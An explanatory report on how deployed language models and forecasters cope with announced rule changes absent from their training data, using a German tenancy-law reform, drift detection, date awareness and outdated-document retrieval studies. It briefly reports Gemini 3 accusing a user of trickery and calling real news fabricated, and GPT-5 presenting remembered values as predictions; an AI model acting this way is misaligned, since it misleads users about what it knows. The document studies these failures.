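# How deployed AI models can handle announced changes that their training data do not show

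## What a foreseeable regime change is, and why a trained model misses it

In forecasting and machine learning, a regime change is a change in the rules or behaviour that generate data, so that relationships learned from earlier data no longer hold. A new tax rate, a change in central bank policy or a shop's first large sale can cause one. Some regime changes come without warning, as in a financial panic. A regime change is foreseeable if somebody announces or schedules it before it takes effect.

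Foreseeable changes are difficult for deployed AI systems. A language model that answers questions and a numerical forecaster that extends a series such as monthly sales both learn from past data. Even when users know exactly what will change and on which day, the past data contain no cases from the new regime. Collecting more past data does not help, because every added case comes from the old regime.

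### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

A predictive model takes an input x, such as the facts of a legal case, and estimates an outcome y, such as who wins. The joint distribution of its training data can be written as P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x), where P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs and P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given the input. Researchers call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift or virtual drift. A regime change is a change in P(y|x), which they call real drift or concept drift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models used in education, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a model trained on known outcomes estimates.

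A change in German tenancy law is one example. Section 574b of the Civil Code lets a tenant object to the termination of a lease on grounds of hardship. Until 31 December 2024 the tenant had to object in writing, which meant a letter with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 text form has been enough, which means a legible declaration on a durable medium, such as an email, that names the person making it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a test question on this change. A landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, the tenant objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord replies that the objection is invalid without a signed letter. The landlord's reply is wrong under the new rule, though it would have been correct until the end of 2024.

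On 1 January 2025, P(y|x) changed because an email with the same wording went from invalid to valid. If tenants had instead started using email more while the old law was in force, P(x) would have changed, since more of the cases would have involved emails. A model trained on the old law would still have answered correctly that those emails were invalid.

### Announcement date, knowledge cutoff and effective date

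Three dates determine what a model can have learned about such a change. The announcement date is when the change becomes public, and the effective date is when the new rule starts to apply. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

The change to section 574b was announced in steps. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, adopted the Act on 26 September 2024, according to the Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, consented on 18 October. The Act was promulgated on 29 October in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (*Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, 2024). Its only change to section 574b is to replace the German for "in writing" with the German for "in text form". The Act gives no calendar date for this change. Under the general rule in Article 74, it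 took effect on the first day of the quarter after promulgation, which was 1 January 2025. If the Act had been promulgated in January, the change would have taken effect on 1 April, and the tenant's email of 20 February would have failed.

Between promulgation and the effective date lay 64 days. Where a model's cutoff falls on this timeline decides what its training data can hold:

| Knowledge cutoff | Training data on section 574b |
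|---|---|
| Before 26 September 2024 | The written-form rule, cases under it, and at most a draft of the change |
| 26 September to 28 October 2024 | Also the adopted text, with no settled start date |
| 29 October to 31 December 2024 | Also the promulgated text, and still no case under the new rule |
| From 1 January 2025 | A growing number of cases under the new rule, among many more under the old one |

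A model with a cutoff in November or December 2024 may therefore have the new rule in its training data without any examples of its use. Prior and colleagues looked for provisions that had changed after November 2024, which suggests that some of the models they tested were in this position. Without outside documents, those models did much worse on questions about changes after their cutoff. If the new text was in their training data, years of writing that treats the old rule as law probably outweighed the few mentions of the coming one. Explanations of the new rule, such as the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund's (2025) that tenants can now object in text form, accumulate only later.

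A model can also make the opposite mistake and apply a new rule too early. The old rule still applied to a tenant who emailed an objection on 10 December 2024, although the new one had already been published. Each version of a rule has a validity interval, the period during which it applies. The correct version is the one whose interval includes the as-of date, which is the date of the facts in the question. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, proposes that a system should be able to identify the legal event that opened a version's interval and any event that closed it.

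One Act can also have many effective dates. As promulgated, parts of this one take effect on dates from 1 January 2024 (retroactively) to 1 January 2030. Commercial leases signed before 2025 keep the old rule on form through 1 January 2026 unless the parties amend them, while new commercial leases fall under the new rule at once, so both regimes produced cases for a year. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call such a period gradual drift. Section 574b changed overnight, which is abrupt drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) models gradual drift as two sets of causal equations, either of which may generate a given case during the transition.

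### Six conditions for forecasting a break

In law, the announcement usually contains the new relation, so anyone who reads the Act can work out that the email is valid. Economic announcements give less information about the new relation. Economists call these changes structural breaks, and Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting one. The break must be predictable, information relevant to it must exist, and that information must be available at the time of the forecast. The forecasting model must incorporate the information, and the forecaster needs a workable method for selecting the model. Finally, the forecasts must be accurate enough to use and come with an accurate measure of their uncertainty.

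Castle and colleagues divide the information into two sets. J holds the regular forces that economists put into their models, such as prices, incomes and interest rates. K holds the causes of sudden shifts, which may come from law, politics, technology or war. Their example is the demand for money in the United Kingdom. Economists had explained this demand using prices, incomes and the interest people gave up by holding money instead of other assets. Then a law, which they cite as the Banking Act of 1984, allowed interest on sight deposits, which customers can withdraw on demand. This made holding money cheaper, so the demand for it changed for any given prices and incomes. The Act belongs to K, while the interest rate on deposits, which changed because of the Act, belongs to J.

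In simplified form, the expected outcome is h₀(J) + h₁(K), where the function h₀ stays constant and the term h₁ is zero in most periods but jumps when a shift occurs. A model trained on a quiet period can estimate h₀ but not h₁, because K never varied. When no shift is under way, a forecaster who lacks some of J makes larger errors that still average out, but lacking K at the moment of a shift makes the errors lean in one direction. Castle and colleagues call unmodelled location shifts, which are jumps in the long-run average of a series, "the most pernicious source of systematic forecast failure".

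Whether P(y|x) changes thus depends on what goes into x. With only the tenant's email as input, it changed on 1 January 2025. If the input also includes the date and the text of the Act, the relation stays put, and the system faces a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. So it makes sense to supply K as an input. Whether a model can make use of an input that it has never seen vary is another matter, and the six conditions show where the trouble sits:

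| Condition | Form of a tenant's objection | Demand for money |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The break is predictable | Yes, unless parliament reverses it first | Yes, in that some shift is likely |
| 2. Relevant information exists | The Act | The Act |
| 3. It is available in time | From 29 October 2024 | Once the Act is public |
| 4. The model embodies it | Met if the text reaches the system, since the text contains the new rule | Open: the Act does not fix how much money people will hold |
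| 5. A method exists for selecting the model | Pick the version by the as-of date | Open: no past data under the new law |
| 6. The forecast is usefully accurate | Yes, if the system picks the right version | Open |

An announcement satisfies the first three conditions. Castle and colleagues restate the fourth as knowing how K shifts the relation, and say the fifth includes estimating the model's parameters before the break. For a one-off event, there may be no history to estimate from and the information may not be numerical, so they suggest that it may have to enter as an adjustment to the forecast. In 2011, they reported having no clear-cut economic example of forecasting a break before it occurred.

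### The Lucas critique

Old data may not be enough to fill the gap in the money example. They show how much more money people held when the interest they gave up fell, but people may respond differently to the fall that the Act will cause. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976, and it is now known as the Lucas critique. He argued that people decide what to buy, save or hold in light of the policy they live under, so a relation estimated under one policy partly reflects that policy and may change with it. Some relations do survive a change of policy, but a good fit to past data is no evidence that a relation will.

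A firm's own policy changes can cause the same difficulty. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online retailer that had never offered discounts above 20% until October 2012, when it launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. The retailer had a model to predict which customers would stop buying, trained on people who made their first purchase between January and September 2012. In those data, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but among customers acquired after the promotion, those who received them were less likely to leave. The model's AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.729 to 0.676 when the model was a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 when it was a combination of decision trees. The promotion also changed the mix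 of customers, so the reversed relation may not explain the whole drop.

The retailer built the model in September 2013, eleven months after it launched the promotion, but still had no outcomes for the customers who had joined since. This was because it counted a customer as lost only after a year without a repeat purchase. Training data can therefore lack examples of a change even after it takes effect, for as long as outcomes take to arrive.

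### Why a drift detector cannot help before the effective date

Engineers often guard deployed models with a drift detector, a program that monitors incoming data and raises an alarm when they stop resembling earlier data. Cerqueira and colleagues explain that most detectors track the model's error rate. Some add up deviations until the total crosses a threshold, while others compare a recent window of data with a reference. The error rate can't be calculated without outcomes, and there are no outcomes under a new rule until it applies. In the tenant's case, the detector has nothing to count until somebody assesses an objection made in 2025.

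When outcomes arrive late, engineers can monitor the inputs instead. But *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that a detector without outcomes can detect only changes that involve P(x), the distribution of inputs. The reform of section 574b did not itself change the emails tenants send. Unless tenants also change how they object, the detector will raise no alarm after the effective date.

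A detector must observe some data before it can raise an alarm, and observing more makes the alarm more accurate but later. Cerqueira and colleagues' scoring rules can count an alarm shortly before a drift begins as correct, since an outside event may cause detectable changes before the drift. They set that allowance to zero for drifts they inject themselves, because nothing in such data changes before the onset. When a change is announced, people may act early and a detector may register their behaviour, but that behaviour is a reaction to the announcement, not a sample of the new regime. If nobody acts early, the data up to the effective date come from the old regime, and a good detector should raise no alarm.

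Methods in the wider field also tend to adapt only after a change appears in the data. Žliobaitė (2010) observed in *Learning under Concept Drift* that most methods assume the next example comes from the same source as the last, though few of their designers say so. Žliobaitė also listed predicting the change as an alternative. The overview sets aside situations where the source of the next example is certain, because one could then split the data in two and train a model on each part. A foreseeable change comes close to that certainty, but there is no data yet for the second part. Prior and colleagues similarly criticize methods that update legal language models over time for adapting only after new statutes or interpretations appear in the training stream.

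### Possible responses

A deployed system has other ways to respond, and most of them use the announcement. A language model can work out today's date and the age of its own knowledge, judge whether the rule it learned still applies, and retrieve the version in force on the as-of date. Its operators can also update it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning on new knowledge, training at the time of use and editing the model directly, alongside retrieval and examples in the input. A numerical forecaster can take the coming change as a covariate, an additional input such as a price or a policy setting. Alternatively, a person or a language model can adjust a baseline forecast made from past data alone. Duan and colleagues recommend training for the worst case among plausible shifts, which neither needs nor uses an announcement. A system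 can also defer, which means passing the case to a person or another system instead of deciding it.

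## Whether a language model knows the date and the age of its knowledge

If a landlord asks a language model whether a tenant's objection, emailed yesterday, is valid, the answer depends on today's date. Under section 574b, the objection is invalid if it was emailed in December 2024 but valid if it was emailed in January 2025. The model also needs some idea of its knowledge cutoff, because rules may have changed since then without the change appearing in the training data.

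A wrong idea of the date is especially harmful when a change is foreseeable. A model with a cutoff in December 2024 may have learned of the reform, but if it treats the end of its training data as the present, it will always treat 1 January 2025 as a future date.

### Two ways to measure a model's current year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) used two tasks to measure what year models take it to be. In the associative task, they gave a model the words "In [year] there" and recorded the probability of each verb that could come next. A high probability for "was" after "In 1960 there" implies that the model treats 1960 as past. The associative current year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together become more probable than "was" and "were". In the declarative task, they asked the model for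 the current year in ten wordings and averaged the answers.

For 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, the associative year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was a year or two too early for eight models, exact for four and a year late for one. It probably tends to be early because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data contain relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite an extreme case that the developer Simon Willison reported in September 2025, in which a Google model with a documented cutoff of June 2025 described December 2024 as the future.

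Models learn the two years at different stages. The associative year comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. OLMo2, an open model with published training data, has two pre-training steps. Between the first step and the second, the smaller version's associative year moved from 2021 to 2023. The year implied by simple counts of which verbs follow "In [year] there" in each step's data also moved later, from 2020 to 2024.

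The declared year becomes consistent only during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the model on example responses. Before that stage, the smaller OLMo2's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten wordings. Afterwards it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any examples containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they instead shifted all the years in the examples by a constant, the declared year moved by almost exactly that amount. Learning to follow instructions apparently makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples determine which year the model gives.

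The researchers also found a single direction in the larger OLMo2's internal activations, at the position of the year, that controls the verb's tense. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another changed the verb. They found no comparable location for the declared year, and the parts of the network that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

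### Attempts to move the two years

An operator who wants to correct a model's date usually puts the current date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the line "The current year is [target year]" for each year from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of the smaller OLMo2 whose fine-tuning had included such a line. The declared year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, while the associative year matched it in 1.7%. When the fine-tuning had not included such a line, the declared year matched in only 50.7%.

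They also tried fine-tuning on shifted years and editing the weights directly, with eight target years each. The results for two of those targets were:

| Method | Declared, target 2029 | Associative, target 2029 | Declared, target 2058 | Associative, target 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2029 | 2029 | 2058 | 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2030 | 2029 | 2058 | 2050 |
| Weight edit aimed at the declared year | 2029 | 2022 | 2058 | 2022 |
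| Weight edit aimed at the associative year | 2023 | 2029 | 2023 | 2060 |

Fine-tuning matched the associative year to the target in one of eight cases. A weight edit aimed at the associative year brought it within six years of every target but left the declared year at 2022 or 2023. The edit aimed at the declared year changed that year but not the associative year.

The 1.7% figure understates how well the system prompt works in ordinary use. Most of the 351 targets lie decades or centuries from the model's cutoff, whereas a deployed model needs a shift of only a few years. The associative year never left the range from 2019 to 2030, so all of the successes, about six, must fall among those 12 target years, where the date line worked about half the time. Results for other models vary a lot and do not improve steadily with size. A date line set the declared year correctly for every target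 in both Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, but the associative year followed in 1.1% of cases for the 9B model and 53.3% for the 27B model.

The researchers also did not test whether a model with a stale associative year gives worse answers about laws or prices. One of their side experiments suggests that the link between the two is weak. They gave OLMo2 the opening "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which names an event of 2026 without its year. The model favoured the past tense, as it did for other events after its cutoff. If the associative year governed how a model treats scheduled events, the model should have favoured the future tense. The study does establish that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the rest of the model's output will fit that year. A model might state the date correctly and still write that a reform "will" take effect when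 it already has.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

To work out the age of its knowledge, a model has to subtract its cutoff from today's date. Developers often publish a cutoff, and a user can also ask the model for one. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared both of these cutoffs with a measured one. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known beforehand, about seven for each week. The same model also scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct ones. An algorithm then searched the scores, ordered by event date, for sudden drops.

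| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
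| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Models' own answers are the least reliable source for their knowledge cutoffs. Grok-4 put its cutoff about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years before the measured drop in its knowledge. Developers' dates are more reliable, but they describe the newest training data, and a model's knowledge can become sparse well before then. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 on average for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the middle period reflects a later, more selective round of training.

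Part of a drop in accuracy can come from refusals, since developers train some models to decline questions about events after a certain date. After its last drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and mostly got the others wrong. A model that keeps answering gives the user no sign that its knowledge is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues saw this when they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required intervention. The model cited older American thresholds without questioning whether they were current. It did not mention that this level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's measured cutoff.

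The benchmark excludes questions about scheduled events, because a model could answer those in advance. Its cutoffs therefore mark where a model's knowledge of past events ends. A model may also know of changes that were announced before its cutoff and are due long after it.

### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

A system could do without an exact cutoff if the model reliably recognized which facts it lacks. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each model first had to pick the right value from three or four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with an admission that it was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers counted only the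 statistics and prices for which the previous month's value would be a wrong answer, and weighted the interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would earn little. With these adjustments, chance accuracy is about 27%.

GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of these facts but claimed knowledge in only 38% of all cases. It was right on 61% of the facts it denied knowing. Llama 3.3 70B made the more dangerous error of claiming knowledge it lacked. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023. Its accuracy dropped about two years before the cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues measured for the same model with news questions, so a single model can have different effective cutoffs for different kinds of fact.

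Qian and colleagues study backtests, in which a forecaster must not already know the outcome, so for them GPT-5's tendency to disclaim knowledge it has is a serious fault. In a deployed assistant, this tendency mainly causes unnecessary searches, and how the model behaves beyond its cutoff matters more. GPT-5 did well there, disclaiming knowledge of practically all the facts from after its knowledge boundary. Llama 3.3 70B did so for 78% of the facts from after its own.

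The researchers also told the models to answer as they would have on an earlier date. The rate at which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. It was presenting remembered values as predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge slightly more often, again with almost the same accuracy. Stating a date evidently changes how a model describes its answers much more readily than it changes the answers. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) uses this kind of manipulation as an audit, estimating a model's effective cutoff by showing, hiding or replacing a task's date.

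A model's internal activations may indicate that a fact is outdated even when the model's answers do not. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes small classifiers, one for each of four models, trained on the model's activations to pick out questions whose answers had changed. The tests used facts the classifiers had not seen and covered only years after each model's cutoff, because otherwise the year alone would give the answer away. The classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.827 and 0.925, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An operator with access to the activations could use such a classifier to decide when to look something up.

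### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to persuade the model that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He showed it news articles and images from 2025, and it replied that they were AI-generated. Then he noticed that he had left the search tool off. With search on, the model looked up the date, accepted it and apologized.

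The lack of search explains only part of this. A post from the same week, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes a case where the system prompt gave the date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model took that date to be in the future and treated a newsletter about recent events as fiction. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported similar reasoning even when the model had search results. When asked who led the American Department of War, Gemini suspected in its reasoning that the news reports were "alternate reality or satire", but it named the right person. The same piece adds that the model nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, though it uses extra processing to do so.

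In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* described a test with 800 prompts to summarize documents dated 2026. A second model checks whether the response, or the reasoning behind it, shows doubt that the year is 2026. To find the cause of these doubts, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, each time with example responses from a different source. The doubts persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the team used the responses that OLMo's developers had chosen.

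The base model and the prompts stayed the same, so an old cutoff cannot be the whole explanation. The model had learned its reaction to unfamiliar dates from the examples. The team traced most of this reaction to 734 prompts for which one of the responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with OLMo's removed the doubts, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Developers apparently have to supply examples of a better reaction to remove the old one.

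Other models may have this problem too. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post reported a quick test in which two of Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, though not much more than a Qwen model did.

### What a date in the system prompt fixes

Developers commonly write the date into the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that the prompt of Meta's Llama 3 includes it, and the Gemini examples show that Google does the same. The effect depends on the product around the model. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that the model gave the right date in Google's consumer app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user attributed the difference to the app's tools, which let the model look up the date.

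A model that uses a date line can compare today's date with an effective date it has learned, and it can search for the current state of a rule. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) cites a measurement by Kaya of ChatGPT sessions that included a web search, in which the share with searches tied to the current year rose from 6% to 87% between January and May 2026.

The date line does not supply the new rule. Suppose a model's prompt gives the date as 21 February 2025. If its cutoff is in November 2024, it may have learned about the reform of section 574b, and can then infer from the date that the new form requirement now applies. If its cutoff is in August 2024, it can infer only that six months have passed. An operator can fill this gap by adding later facts to the prompt, such as that tenants may now object by email. But this covers only the changes the operator thought of, and somebody has to keep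 the list up to date.

The prompt can also state the model's cutoff, which is safer than relying on the model's own estimate. The cutoff given by the developer may still be too late. For GPT-OSS-120B, it is ten months after the drop that Pęzik and colleagues measured, so the model will underestimate the age of its knowledge if it subtracts that cutoff from today's date.

In a long session, a date written at the start becomes outdated. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that looks up a rule on 31 December should look it up again before answering a question about it two days later. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) introduced a test of whether agents consider how much time has passed when they decide to call a tool. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that agents keep failing this test even when each message has a timestamp.

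## Judging whether a rule or document still applies

A model that knows today's date still has to decide which rule to apply. It can draw on its parametric knowledge (what it stored in its weights during training) or on text in its input. Operators often supply that text through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model. Researchers call a disagreement between the input text and the model's parametric knowledge a context-memory conflict.

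A model's training data and the documents in its input can each be out of date. Suppose a tenant asks in March 2025 about an objection emailed that month. A model trained before the reform of section 574b may apply the old written-form rule even when its input contains the new text. Another model may have learned the new rule but apply the old one because a search returned a tenants' guide from 2023. Fixing one error can make the other worse, since an instruction to trust the documents also applies to outdated ones.

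Legal documents are often out of date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, compares the statutes that courts cited with the text current on 1 September 2026. Of 156,650 decisions, 79,394 (51%) cite law that has since changed. The paper also audits 53 legal benchmarks and finds that none grades a model on which version of a statute it used.

### Models that keep to the familiar rule

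Experiments in 2023 showed that language models often fall back on a familiar rule when the prompt changes it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave models ordinary tasks under altered assumptions, such as adding numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, and GPT-4 did much worse on the altered versions. McKenzie and colleagues studied inverse scaling, the tendency of larger models to do worse on some tasks. Their work included redefinition tasks, in which a model must answer a question using a new meaning that the prompt gives to a word or symbol.

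Some recent models rarely make this error when the prompt states the change plainly. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) reran 1,244 of the redefinition items. GPT-6-astra used the stated meaning in 99.8% of cases and GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 63.0%.

Longer problems give a model more chances to fall back on a familiar solution. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solutions failed. One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, so their number stays constant. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, changed this to "temporarily infertile" and produced the familiar Fibonacci sequence. To separate this error from misreading, the researchers also scored only the responses whose early steps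 correctly included the altered condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 74% of these right with extended reasoning off and 38% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 66%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 70%.

Some of the models treated the altered condition as a typing error. This resembles Gemini's reaction to unexpected dates. Prompts that addressed such misreadings, for instance by stating that the problem contained no typing errors, raised Qwen3-32B's score on one set of altered math problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how much extended reasoning hurts today's models.

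The problem persists when extended reasoning is turned off. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) tested nine models without extended reasoning on 30 popular riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, whereas 100 human participants scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail on the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and usually switched to a literal answer when the riddle called for one.

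When a rule has changed, a model can also give an answer that is wrong under both the old and new versions. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual questions with fictitious versions that require the same reasoning. Models that failed on a fictitious version rarely gave the answer to the original question. An operator who checks a model's output only for the old rule will therefore miss some errors.

Evidence from law is more limited. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) cites LawShift, a 2025 benchmark, as showing that models often fail to adjust their judgments properly after a statute is revised.

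A model may also never receive the text that changes the rule. Wu and Xiao give the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an exhibit. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks, without indicating that the term has a narrow meaning. In their retrieval tests on contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages included the relevant definition. On invented documents that redefined common words, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.46). A new rule that keeps the old vocabulary could cause the same kind of error.

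### Models that follow the supplied text

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether models follow a document or their training when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares a 2021 study in which models kept their trained answer 47% of the time with a 2024 study in which they followed the document 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped a name into an existing passage, so the rest of the passage no longer fitted, while the 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

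Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and gave them a sentence containing a wrong answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then saw the sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models followed the sentence less often when the fact was well known. In this second setting, Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 85% of the most obscure subjects and 54% of the most popular ones.

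A rule that has stood for decades is probably closer to a well-known fact, so a model may be less likely to give it up, especially if the user provides the new text only after the model has answered. But the sentences in this experiment were false, and a model might treat a real new statute differently.

Models can rely on legal documents so heavily that a misleading one leaves them less accurate than having none. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about pairs of European Union acts in which one act affects the other, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the two acts in its input. When the researchers altered the acts to include misleading dates, scope, legal hierarchy or background, its accuracy fell to 14.0%. It must have got wrong at least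 four in five of the questions it had answered correctly from memory, although the prompt allowed it to disregard misleading text. Larger models were no better at resisting the misleading text, with GPT-OSS-120B scoring 13.4% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scoring 31.8%.

### The stale-document study

An expired document, unlike a false one, was once correct. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. Each case has a question, the current and superseded answers, and a short document supporting each answer.

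The poisoning rate P measures how often the outdated document makes a model wrong when it would otherwise be right:

P = (1/|E|) · Σ 1[ŷ(q, d, t_stale) ≠ y*]

The sum runs over E, the set of questions the model answers correctly without a document. For each question q, ŷ is the model's answer when it also has document d at t_stale, a date after the document has expired, and y* is the correct answer at that date. The bracket is 1 if ŷ and y* differ and 0 if they match, so P is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong when the model has the document.

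When the document had only a neutral heading giving its year, P on the medical questions was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge raised P to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. Without the instruction, a heading that called the outdated document "most current" raised Qwen's P to 61% but hardly affected Llama's.

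The next table gives P with both the instruction and the "most current" heading:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were not consistently safer. In a separate test, one outdated document led GPT-5.5 to change 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

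The rates in the table partly reflect how well the models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to prefer the document and wrongly described it as current. The 30% and 37% are better estimates of how often a small model defers to the document without such a prompt. But many operators tell their models to rely on retrieved documents, and they should expect something closer to the higher rates.

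Ahmed and colleagues also ran the medical questions with the up-to-date document and the instruction to follow it. Six models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, and they corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without the document. The models could evidently use a document well, but they gave too little regard to whether a document had expired before following it.

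Asking a model to label the document first may not solve this. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. It still failed 35 of the 53 comparison questions when a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated document.

### The same document on two dates

The outdated and current documents recommend different things, so comparing them cannot show whether a model takes account of time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore selected 50 reversals with a clear end date and showed the models the same old document on two evaluation dates, one before it expired and one after. They also kept the question, the two answer options and the instructions the same.

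The study measured the applicability gap, G = R(1) − R(0), where R(1) is how often the model chooses the old answer while the document is valid and R(0) is how often it does so after the document has expired. A model that always switches at the right time has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the date has a gap of 0. In one condition, the prompt gave only the dates. In two others, it also stated when the document stopped applying, in a sentence in one and a small table in the other.

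| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made 6 of the 50 required switches. With a stated end, it made all 50 in either format.

A model given only dates has to recall that the guidance changed and when, whereas a model given a stated end of validity only has to compare two dates. The experiment therefore shows that large models need the end of validity in the prompt, not that they are bad at reasoning about time. This is encouraging for foreseeable changes because the announcement normally includes that date. An operator could have added "applies until 31 December 2024" to every document on the old form rule as soon as the reform was officially published. The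 small models' low gaps suggest that the label would help them much less.

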